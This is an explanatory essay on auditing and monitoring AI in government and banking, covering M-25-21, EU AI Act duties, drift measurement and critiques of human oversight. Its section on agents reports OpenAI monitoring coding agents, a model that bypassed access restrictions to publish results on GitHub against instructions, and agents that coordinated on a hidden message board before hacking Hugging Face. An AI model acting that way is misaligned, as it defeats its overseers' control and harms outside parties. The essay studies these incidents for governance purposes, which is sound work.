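The second practice is an AI impact assessment. It covers the tool's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. If the agency now reviews the oldest claims first, the assessment should show whether the tool's ranking finds more people who have recovered than the current order does. Under the 2024 policy, agencies were also supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, which might include hiring more reviewers. Officials later cut this wording, and Friedler and Selbst cannot tell whether the aim was to weaken the requirement or to shorten the text.

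The assessment also needs an independent review and a signature. The reviewer works for the agency but must have taken no part in developing the system. The reviewer has to point out any concerns or gaps to the official who decides whether to accept the risk and who must sign, but cannot block the tool. M-25-21 does not specify whom the reviewer should report to, and it encourages agencies to let officials accountable for the results of the work accept the risk, at the lowest appropriate level. For the disability tool, that could well be the head of claims reviews, who understands the work best but also has a backlog to clear.

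### While the tool is in use

Once the tool is running, the agency must monitor it for adverse effects, including those caused by changes in the system, the data or the context. For example, if a hospital group switched to new software and thousands of medical histories started to arrive incomplete, the ranking could move that group's patients to the top of the list. The agency should catch this through monitoring and must respond with "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst think the phrase is vague enough to let officials do little about discrimination and still argue that they have complied.

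The fourth practice is training. The agency must train caseworkers on the specific system and repeat the training periodically. They would need to learn that a rank only sets the order of reviews and is not evidence that anyone has recovered. The agency must also assess whether they can interpret the output and act on it properly.

The next requirement is human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe, where practicable, that minimises the risk of significant harm. A sensible fail-safe here would keep every payment going until a caseworker had finished the review, and let a manager return to the old order if the ranking went wrong. M-25-21 accepts that human approval is sometimes impracticable, as when an automatic safety mechanism has to act at once, but nothing about a disability review is that urgent.

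People affected by AI-enabled decisions must also have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The agency can save effort by using its existing appeals process. But a claimant who appeals the loss of the benefit may not know that a tool chose the claim for review, and so cannot question that choice. The 2024 policy required agencies to notify people negatively affected by AI and to let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions. M-25-21 dropped both requirements, which Friedler and Selbst interpret as a shift away from individual rights.

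The last practice is to collect feedback. The agency has to give users and the public a way to comment on the system, where appropriate, and take their comments into account. It could hold hearings, watch people use the tool or survey claimants after a review. Caseworkers would probably be the first to notice the odd results in rural districts, but their comments help only if someone reads them.

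### What an auditor would find later

Each practice leaves evidence, but most of it stays inside the agency. The public part is the use case inventory, which lists the AI systems an agency uses and gives facts about each. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to answer risk questions, most of them multiple choice, for every fully deployed high-impact use.

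| Practice | What the inventory asks | What an auditor would want from the agency's files |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Whether the agency tested | The sample of claims, the reviewers' own decisions, and error rates by district |
| Impact assessment | Whether one exists, the potential impacts, and whether an independent review took place | The full assessment, the reviewer's comments and the signature |
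| Monitoring | Whether there is a process | Dated results, including the bad months |
| Staff training | Whether the agency has set it up | Course material and each caseworker's assessment |
| Oversight and fail-safe | Whether there is a fail-safe | Logs of ranks, caseworkers' actions, and each use of the fail-safe |
| Appeals | Whether there is a process | Outcomes of appeals, matched to the claimants' ranks |
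| Feedback | What steps the agency took | Comments received and changes made in response |

An agency could truthfully report that it had tested the disability tool even if the tool had performed badly. The inventory is still useful because an auditor can learn from it that a test took place and ask for the results.

However, the results may no longer exist. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an AI output is likely to be a federal record if an agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. Some of these records count as "intermediary", and staff are allowed to destroy them once they have created the next record in the chain. An audit trail that an employee keeps only for personal convenience is probably not a federal record. Depending on how the agency classified the weekly rankings, an auditor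 who arrived two years later might find all the decision letters but none of the rankings behind them.

### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. For the disability tool, that would mean going back to reviewing the oldest claims first. This is a stronger remedy than most auditors can offer, but it depends on the agency finding itself at fault. OMB can ask for the paperwork, and Friedler and Selbst note that the requirements mostly concern procedures because OMB can check those without knowing the field. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it alone to make the agency stop.

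An agency can keep using a tool that does not meet the practices in two ways. The first is a waiver from its chief AI officer, the senior official who both promotes AI and oversees compliance. After assessing the particular system and its context, the officer must conclude in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A backlog of disability reviews might meet the second condition, depending on how the officer defines "critical". The officer cannot delegate the decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. If it does not disclose the use itself, it must still publish the number of such uses and how many requirements it has waived for each.

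A pilot of limited scale and duration is also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must let people opt in or out when possible and apply the minimum practices where practicable. A three-month trial in one district could qualify, even though claimants there would receive real letters.

### The deployer's duties in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a European benefits agency with the same tool will have to do once the rules for Annex III uses apply. The agency must:

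- follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the tool, and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- check that the tool is in the EU database, and not use it if it is missing;
- tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them;
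- suspend the tool if there is reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the regulator.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence that an institution has met its duty to assign oversight. An auditor should be able to find a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, what triggers an intervention, whom to alert, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, because an auditor who comes once a year could find half the year's logs gone.

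Article 27 of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The agency would describe how it handles claims, who is likely to be affected and how, what human oversight there is, and where people can complain. It would then send the results to the regulator. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work, but the earlier assessment may miss the local facts that are the reason for asking deployers to do one.

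Neither article requires the agency to test the tool on its own claims or have an uninvolved colleague review the assessment. The European rules leave more of the testing to the provider and put more emphasis on informing people outside the agency. In the rural example, staff who followed M-25-21 would be more likely to find the fault before launch. Under the AI Act, claimants would at least know about the tool, and a regulator would be more likely to hear about the fault afterwards.

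### Model risk management in banks

Banks have checked their own models for much longer. US regulators issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model risk in general in 2011. They replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. At the same time, the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew the 1997 document in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators. Its most useful idea for AI is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. By comparison, M-25-21 requires only that the reviewer took no part in development, so a junior analyst with no medical knowledge could review the disability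 tool.

To validate a bank's model, experts examine whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as products, clients and markets change. Validation normally starts before the bank first uses the model, though a bank with an urgent need can use it sooner with extra controls. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, and should validate those it buys even when the vendor withholds the code.

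Banks have a financial motive to check their own models that a benefits agency lacks. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and a lender loses money if its model underestimates defaults. An agency that wrongly stops a disability payment saves money, at least until the claimant appeals. Even a bank has less reason to worry about creditworthy applicants its model rejects, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

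The current guidance is also narrower than its reputation as a precedent suggests. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. Banks will not face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

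### Keeping internal auditors separate

Banks that use internal audit for model risk add another check. Internal auditors generally examine whether the people who validate models are rigorous and follow the bank's policies, rather than validating the models themselves. In the disability agency, the reviewer would look for faults in the tool's assessment, and an internal auditor would check whether the reviewer had the time and skill to find any.

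*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how to keep such auditors independent. It focuses on catastrophic risks and developers of the most advanced models, but the structure comes from ordinary internal auditing. A chief audit executive proposes a plan for the coming months, and the board approves it. The auditors report directly to the board or its audit committee and have no incentives tied to launching a model. They sit outside the product teams and the safety team, whose work they also check. Someone who moves from one of those teams into audit needs a cooling-off period before auditing controls they recently helped design.

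The question of who should employ the auditors is harder to settle. An outside firm looks more independent, but in-house auditors know how the work is done in practice and can see sensitive material without it leaving the institution. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists when necessary. The British bank Monzo used all three arrangements between 2018 and 2024, starting with a fully outsourced function and ending with a largely in-house one.

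The auditors also have to check how systems work in practice, not just how they are governed. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known weaknesses in its software. For the disability tool, a governance audit would confirm that someone signed the impact assessment, but only an audit of the working system would show whether the fail-safe keeps payments going.

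Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Their proposals are plausible, but they are based on auditing standards and practice elsewhere, not on a trial showing that separate auditors find more faults in AI.

### When insiders want the tool

Separate teams may not help much if everyone in the institution answers to someone who wants the tool. In US agencies, this conflict is part of the chief AI officer's job. MeriTalk quotes a fact sheet on M-25-21 that recasts these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and they also grant waivers.

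Officials can also exempt a tool from the rules by how they classify it. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants is unlikely to need the extra risk management. That may be correct where the AI is not the principal basis for a decision, but the office making this judgment is also trying to get agencies to use more AI in hiring.

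DHS has gone further with a directive that took effect in September 2026, which allows its chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told FedScoop, objecting that the privacy and civil rights offices do not review these waivers and that the waivers never expire. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the annual recertification and public summaries in M-25-21 should still apply when DHS waives a minimum practice. It is not clear that they would apply if DHS waived its own ban on improper mass surveillance.

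One reply to the objection is to give reviewers someone else to report to. M-25-21 requires the larger agencies to have an AI governance board chaired at deputy secretary level, with members from the privacy, civil rights and legal offices. At the Department of Transportation, a review committee advises the chief AI officer on risks to safety and rights and also reports its findings at board meetings, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). A chief AI officer who overrules the committee has to do so in front of senior colleagues. But the chief AI officer is the board's vice-chair, and everyone on the board works for the same agency head.

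The other reply is publicity, since OMB does not let agencies leave an AI use out of the public inventory to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency, administrative error or violations of law. Journalists, claimants' lawyers and legislators can then ask about tools they would otherwise never have heard of. The inventory is much weaker as a check on quality, because the agency writes its own answers and most of those answers only confirm that a process exists.

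Canada's rules offer more on both counts. A department fills in a questionnaire that produces a risk score for its system, and publishes the completed assessment, as Friedler and Selbst describe. Planned safeguards can lower the score, so a department has some room to argue for a lower tier. At the highest tier, though, the department cannot approve its own system, and the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, makes the decision.

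## The view that software should do most of the monitoring

Canada's Treasury Board can refuse to approve a system, but neither the Board nor the department can read every decision the system makes after launch. Some people conclude that software should monitor everything and send people only the few cases that need judgment. Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues for this in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). A single fraud model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour, and Kazim calls supervising such systems one decision at a time "a comforting fiction". At best, human reviewers can explain a failure after the damage is done. Kazim has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but he is right that such systems make too many decisions for people to review individually.

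The main attraction of automated monitoring is coverage. Suppose the housing-benefit tool scores 10,000 claims a month and a supervisor rereads 100 of them at random. A district that sends in 1% of the claims will have about one claim in that sample, so the supervisor is unlikely to notice if the tool starts flagging half the claimants there. Software can compare all 100 of the district's claims with the previous month's. It also doesn't get tired, as Shark points out in *AI auditing AI*, and it can report a problem while there is still time to act.

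Supporters would still give people a role. In Kazim's scheme, people set the rules and thresholds, a separate system monitors, and the software logs its actions so that people can inspect and reverse them. Shark, who teaches at George Mason University's school of policy and government, also wants people to make the final decisions.

### From a log entry to a paused system

At the housing-benefit agency, the monitoring would run in five steps, and someone would have to set a limit or make a choice at each step.

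1. The software logs each claim's data, the tool's output and the caseworker's response. The agency's managers and lawyers decide how long to keep these records, subject to any legal minimum.
2. It compares the new records with a baseline, such as the share of claims that the tool flagged during local evaluation. The agency's statisticians choose the baseline and work out how much the figure normally varies. They could use statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that treats a result outside the normal range as a breach, which *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes for hospitals.
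3. It raises an alert when the difference passes a limit. Statisticians can estimate how many false alarms a limit will produce, but the managers who have to staff the investigations should decide how many they can accept.
4. It routes the alert to someone who can deal with it. An odd score on one claim might go to a senior caseworker, and a jump in flags across a district to the manager responsible for the tool. *AI Application Operations* (2026) describes the use of runbooks, guides written in advance that specify who owns a problem, how to assess it and how to return to an earlier version.
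5. It pauses the tool if the figures pass a more serious limit. The official who answers for the payments should set that limit before launch. Payments should continue during a pause, because an alarm about wrongly stopped payments could otherwise stop even more of them.

The provider can suggest limits because it knows the model best, but it has a commercial reason to avoid pauses. Some official guidance already recommends parts of this chain. Singapore's framework for AI agents calls for continuous monitoring with alert thresholds and failsafes, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. For hospitals, *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends assigning responsibility for monitoring and setting "stop rules", and warns that many institutions deploy AI without a sustainable way to monitor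 it.

### Measuring drift

Much of the comparison in step 2 is a search for drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. The inputs can change, as when a factory closes and many people claim for the first time. The relationship between inputs and outcomes can change. For example, a sudden rise in declared rent might once have suggested fraud, but after a rent freeze ends it probably means a new lease. The overall share of fraudulent claims can also change, so the old threshold flags too many people or too few.

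Banks commonly look for changed inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into groups, called bins, and compares each bin's actual share of cases now with its expected share, usually the one it had when the bank built the model:

PSI = the sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Any bin that grows or shrinks adds a positive amount, because its two factors have the same sign.

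Suppose the housing-benefit tool flagged 20% of claims during evaluation and now flags 30%.

| Bin | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Not flagged | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.134 | 0.013 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.054 |

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary rule of thumb. An index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. At 0.054, no alert goes out, even though the tool now flags 1,000 more people a month. The flagged share would have to reach about 34% before the index passed 0.1, and about 43% before it passed 0.25.

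The rule of thumb also ignores the number of cases. A rise from 10 flags to 15 among 50 claims gives the same index as a rise from 2,000 to 3,000 among 10,000, but only the first could be chance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, which would help an agency tell these situations apart. But ordinary significance tests can be too sensitive when there are many cases. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a test on 100,000 clients rejects the hypothesis of stability because the share of men has moved from 50% to 50.5%, which few practitioners would worry about.

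Results near a limit are erratic as well. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulated shift where the average index was above the limit of 0.25, but 27.5% of the samples still fell below it. Monitoring many inputs at once causes false alarms instead. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tracked 22 inputs with a similar measure and a limit of 0.1, and random noise occasionally triggered alerts before any drift had begun.

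Du Pisanie and colleagues also review a simpler measure, the largest relative change in any bin. The business sets the limit for this change, choosing a lower one where an inaccurate model would have worse consequences. In the housing-benefit example, flagged claims have risen by half, so any limit below 50% would produce an alert. Small bins can trigger alerts too easily, but the agency would be wise to use this measure for the flagged share, because each extra flag may delay a claimant's rent money.

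None of these measures shows why something changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks everyone's credit file for marketing, which makes every customer look riskier although nobody's actual risk has changed. Similarly, either a redesigned claim form or a real wave of fraud could push the flagged share to 30%, and someone has to investigate to find out which it was.

### When the true outcome comes late or never

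The agency mainly wants to know whether the tool is still accurate, and for that it needs true outcomes. A bank that lends to 100 customers with an average 5% risk of default over the next year must wait the full year to see whether about five default. Banks usually discover card fraud within days or weeks, while some clinical outcomes take years. Solozobov calls this wait the "blind period". A flagged housing-benefit claim might take months to settle if the claimant appeals, and most unflagged claims have no known outcome.

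*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested how delays in learning outcomes affect an accuracy alarm. The alarm was set to go off when a mental-health model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5%. With instant outcomes, it went off soon after the decline began, but with a one-month delay it never went off during the simulation, which covered little more than a month. It might well have gone off later, but by then the model would have been performing badly for weeks.

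Solozobov tested whether other signals can fill the gap, using about 590,000 transactions with artificial drift and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. The combined signals detected drift every time the inputs had changed. They missed it when the link between inputs and fraud had changed but the inputs looked the same, and no method that examines only the inputs can detect that. Fraudsters have an incentive to cause this kind of drift because they want fraudulent transactions to resemble legitimate ones.

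Some methods use the model's own confidence to estimate its accuracy. According to Solozobov, these methods typically overestimate performance after such a change, when the institution most needs a correct figure. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead proposes using disagreement between models to detect harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

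Automation can also remove outcomes that used to be available. If AI reports normal chest X-rays by itself, the hospital no longer has a radiologist's report to compare with the AI's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those scans. Where radiologists still write reports, a language model can extract the diagnoses and compare them with an imaging system's predictions, leaving clinical staff to inspect the disagreements. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), which describes this method, warns that the extracted diagnoses may be wrong. So an agency would also have to check a sample of the language model's work.

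### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest account of these difficulties comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, draw on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One workshop had 33 federal experts, another had 26 experts from universities, industry and civil society, and the largest, for NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 participants. The report divides monitoring into six categories:

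- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure;
- human factors, or whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws, standards and other rules;
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes human flourishing.

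The PSI falls under functionality. It would not show the housing-benefit agency that caseworkers had stopped reading the files, which is a question of human factors. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, because the topic made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature.

One barrier is fragmented logs. The provider's servers might produce the score, the agency's own system might record what the caseworker did, and a contractor might make the payment. Unless the three sets of records share a claim number and reliable timestamps, nobody can reconstruct what happened to a claimant. Another barrier is that human-driven monitoring is hard to scale when an institution rapidly adds users or locations. This supports Kazim's diagnosis. Participants asked how to combine human review with AI models that judge outputs.

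Monitoring software faces other barriers. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods, and workshop participants asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Logs can expose private information. Some participants did not know what they should do after detecting an anomaly, or who had the authority to act on it. One warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", so an organisation that buys monitoring software still needs to hire people who understand it.

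NIST did not measure how common each problem is, the quotations come from notes, and the literature review stops in June 2025. The evidence from hospitals is similar, however. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring there as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic found few published reports of practical experience when they stepped up monitoring of the 17 algorithms they had released into the clinic's radiology practice.

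### What AI reviewers add to fixed rules

A fixed rule catches problems its author anticipated, such as a missing income figure or two claims with the same bank account. It cannot check whether a caseworker's written reason for stopping a payment follows from the documents in the file. A language model can attempt this check on every file, using a technique called "LLM-as-a-judge". Shark describes other uses for AI auditors, including inventing difficult test cases and working out which factors most influenced a decision.

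The reviewing model needs the whole file, because the caseworker's note alone can show whether the reasoning is coherent but not whether the facts are right. A narrow question, such as whether any document contradicts the stated reason, is easier to check than a broad one about fairness. The model should also cite the passage behind each alert so that a person can quickly confirm or dismiss the alert. The agency might let the model hold back a letter that stops a payment, since staff can easily release the letter later, but not let it send one.

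Some AI reviewers are much more specialised. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* presents a model that monitors a brain-bleed detector case by case. The aim is to tell doctors how far to trust each result as it comes in, whereas existing methods need radiologists to label scans afterwards.

OpenAI uses AI reviewers to monitor the agents that write its code. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a staff member reports that the company's most powerful models review 99.9% of these agents' traffic. The reviewer sees everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. More severe cases go to people within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK, the system monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 led to moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing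 the system, and none led to an alert at the highest level.

Fewer than one session in 10,000 therefore produced a moderate alert, the kind of saving in human attention that supporters promise. The figures do not show how many bad sessions the reviewer missed. The reviewer flagged every case that employees had reported independently, but one reader of the staff member's post called that a low bar and asked how well it would work against attacks designed to evade it. The staff member replied that such testing was now a high priority.

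### When the monitored system is an agent

An agent carries out a task over many steps, which can be unacceptable together even if each is acceptable on its own. A housing-benefit agent might read a medical note to confirm a claimant's disability, summarise the note in the case file, and later attach the file to a routine letter to the claimant's landlord. A monitor that checked one step at a time could approve all three, and the landlord would learn the diagnosis.

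OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from the company's own research. Staff had told a model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed a benchmark's general instructions and published the results on GitHub, a public code site, bypassing its access restrictions to do so. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused use of the model. It then built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened.

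OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour and the company was evaluating its own monitor.

Monitoring software cannot catch problems in work it isn't used on. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they had been working together for months through a message board that staff did not know about. OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

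OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company has since widened its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If a serious breach seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

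OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A benefits agency would not need token-level detectors, but it could copy the rule for uncertain cases. If nobody could explain a jump in flags by the end of the day, the agency would stop the tool and continue payments.

Reading an agent's records afterwards can be expensive too. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team still had doubts about the accuracy of the AI's account.

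### Whether more software hides an unstable system

Critics object that an institution should repair or withdraw AI that is too unstable to run unattended, and that adding more AI gives managers an excuse to do neither. Shark, who supports AI auditing, partly agrees, conceding that officials may trust "AI-certified AI" without asking how the checking works, that two models trained on similar data may share the same biases, and that somebody has to audit the AI auditor.

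The effect on people may be just as serious. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, and that agents' current design contributes to this. Caseworkers who see only the strange cases software sends them could forget what an ordinary claim looks like, and then judge the strange ones badly. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to design for overseers' needs and counteract the loss of skill. Giving caseworkers some ordinary files chosen at random would be one way to do this, and would also provide true outcomes for claims the tool did not flag.

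Kazim replies that AI monitoring resembles police governing themselves only if it is self-referential and opaque, which is why the scheme calls for an independent monitor and records that people can inspect. OpenAI's staff member faced a similar question when a reader asked whether a scheming model would report itself. The staff member answered that the company checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models. Using different monitors reduces the risk of shared blind spots, but one company still builds both the agents and the monitors.

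OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is better evidence for the reply. Tests before deployment had missed the behaviour, but monitoring software exposed it during limited use, and managers were willing to withdraw the model while the company improved the training and wrote new tests. An agency under pressure to clear a backlog might raise the alert limit instead. It could guard against this by requiring a written reason for any change to a limit and making the responsible official repair or withdraw any tool that repeatedly exceeds the same limit. An auditor could then compare the log of alerts with the record of repairs.

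## The view that required oversight and audits give false assurance

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that people cannot reliably review an algorithm's recommendations, which is the most common check. He argues that requiring this review does harm because it makes officials and the public comfortable with systems they ought to reject. He therefore disputes, for human review, an assumption shared by supporters of outside auditing, self-checking and monitoring software, that a required check protects people better than no check.

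Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment at the moment a system produces a particular prediction or decision. This includes a caseworker who reads a flagged housing-benefit claim, but not a manager who studies the monthly totals.

### What the policies ask of people

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world. They comprised 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, court rulings and similar papers on disputed American risk scores. They take three approaches:

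- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's rules, for example, require a human to make the final decision when a system's likely impact is high.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

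The restriction on solely automated decisions is the easiest to evade, because an agency can have a caseworker click "approve" on every file. Many of these laws also let people request human review afterwards. That review comes after the rent money has failed to arrive, and it helps only claimants who know about the right and have the means to use it.

Green argues that discretion fails because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges have trusted algorithms too little, frequently overriding advice to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Meaningful input works no better, since experiments suggest that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Green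 does cite one contrary evaluation, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

Agencies tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction.

### How a safeguard can protect the system

If reviewers miss a system's errors, a rule that relies on their review leaves the errors in place and removes the main objection to the system. Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, the reoffending score, in sentencing. The court was worried about errors, bias and due process, but it allowed the score as long as judges used their discretion and did not let it determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning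 that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green finds this reasoning circular. If a score must never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge. If it is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and then its errors matter. The court doubted the quality of COMPAS, and telling judges to be careful did not improve it.

Requiring human oversight also shifts blame to the people with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have done better, but they had not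 chosen the technology.

Leaders can thus take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame its users when it fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when critics objected. In the housing-benefit agency, the managers who bought the tool and set the number of files per morning could point to the caseworker's name on the decision. Green thinks even reliable oversight would make it harder to hold agency leaders and vendors to account.

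### What Green would require instead

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would require an agency to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. Green does not want to ban algorithms or let them run alone.

It would first have to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as police use of facial recognition, no matter how accurate the technology became. For other uses, whether the algorithm belongs depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, open testing supports trust in the algorithm.

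| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Deciding whether a claimant concealed a lodger or forgot to mention one takes a great deal of discretion, unlike checking that the rent on a claim matches the lease.

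The agency would also need evidence that people and the algorithm can work together. Developers would start with quick laboratory experiments on members of the public to find where the collaboration fails, then repeat them with practitioners. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could oversee the algorithm, and it would have to keep tracking how staff used it. Until the agency had such evidence, everyone should assume that the oversight does not work.

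Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval after a public meeting. M-25-21, by contrast, leaves the decision to an official inside the agency.

### Distrust by design

Johann Laux, of the University of Oxford, supports Green's demand for evidence and adds an idea from democratic theory. Citizens have good reason to trust a democracy partly because its institutions assume that officials may be incompetent or self-serving, and so provide for elections, courts and separate powers. Laux would apply this "institutionalised distrust" to the people who oversee AI, both those who can change a decision before it takes effect and those, such as auditors, who can only correct it later. There are six principles:

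- **Justification:** the institution gives reasons for its oversight arrangements and evidence that they work.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not become dependent on a client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which makes one person's bias or bad motive less decisive.
- **Limited competence:** no oversight body has unchecked power, and others have enough expertise to challenge it.
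- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can contest failures of oversight through appeals or the courts.
- **Transparency:** the public can see how the oversight works and how well it performs.

Some of these measures conflict. Rotation can remove an auditor who has just learned how a system works. Laux also doubts that the AI Act's rule that two people must check biometric matches improves judgment much, because pooling opinions rarely helps with fewer than three people. An experiment can count the injuries that overseers prevented, but it is harder to measure how well they protect rights when people disagree about what a fair outcome is.

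An article in The Parliament Magazine, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, called for randomised controlled trials of oversight as part of conformity assessment. A provider of the housing-benefit tool might give half of a group of caseworkers the tool's advice, including some bad advice, and compare the decisions of both halves with the right answers. If a system had biases that people could not prevent, nobody should use it in that form. Article 14, as adopted, does not call for such a trial.

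### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

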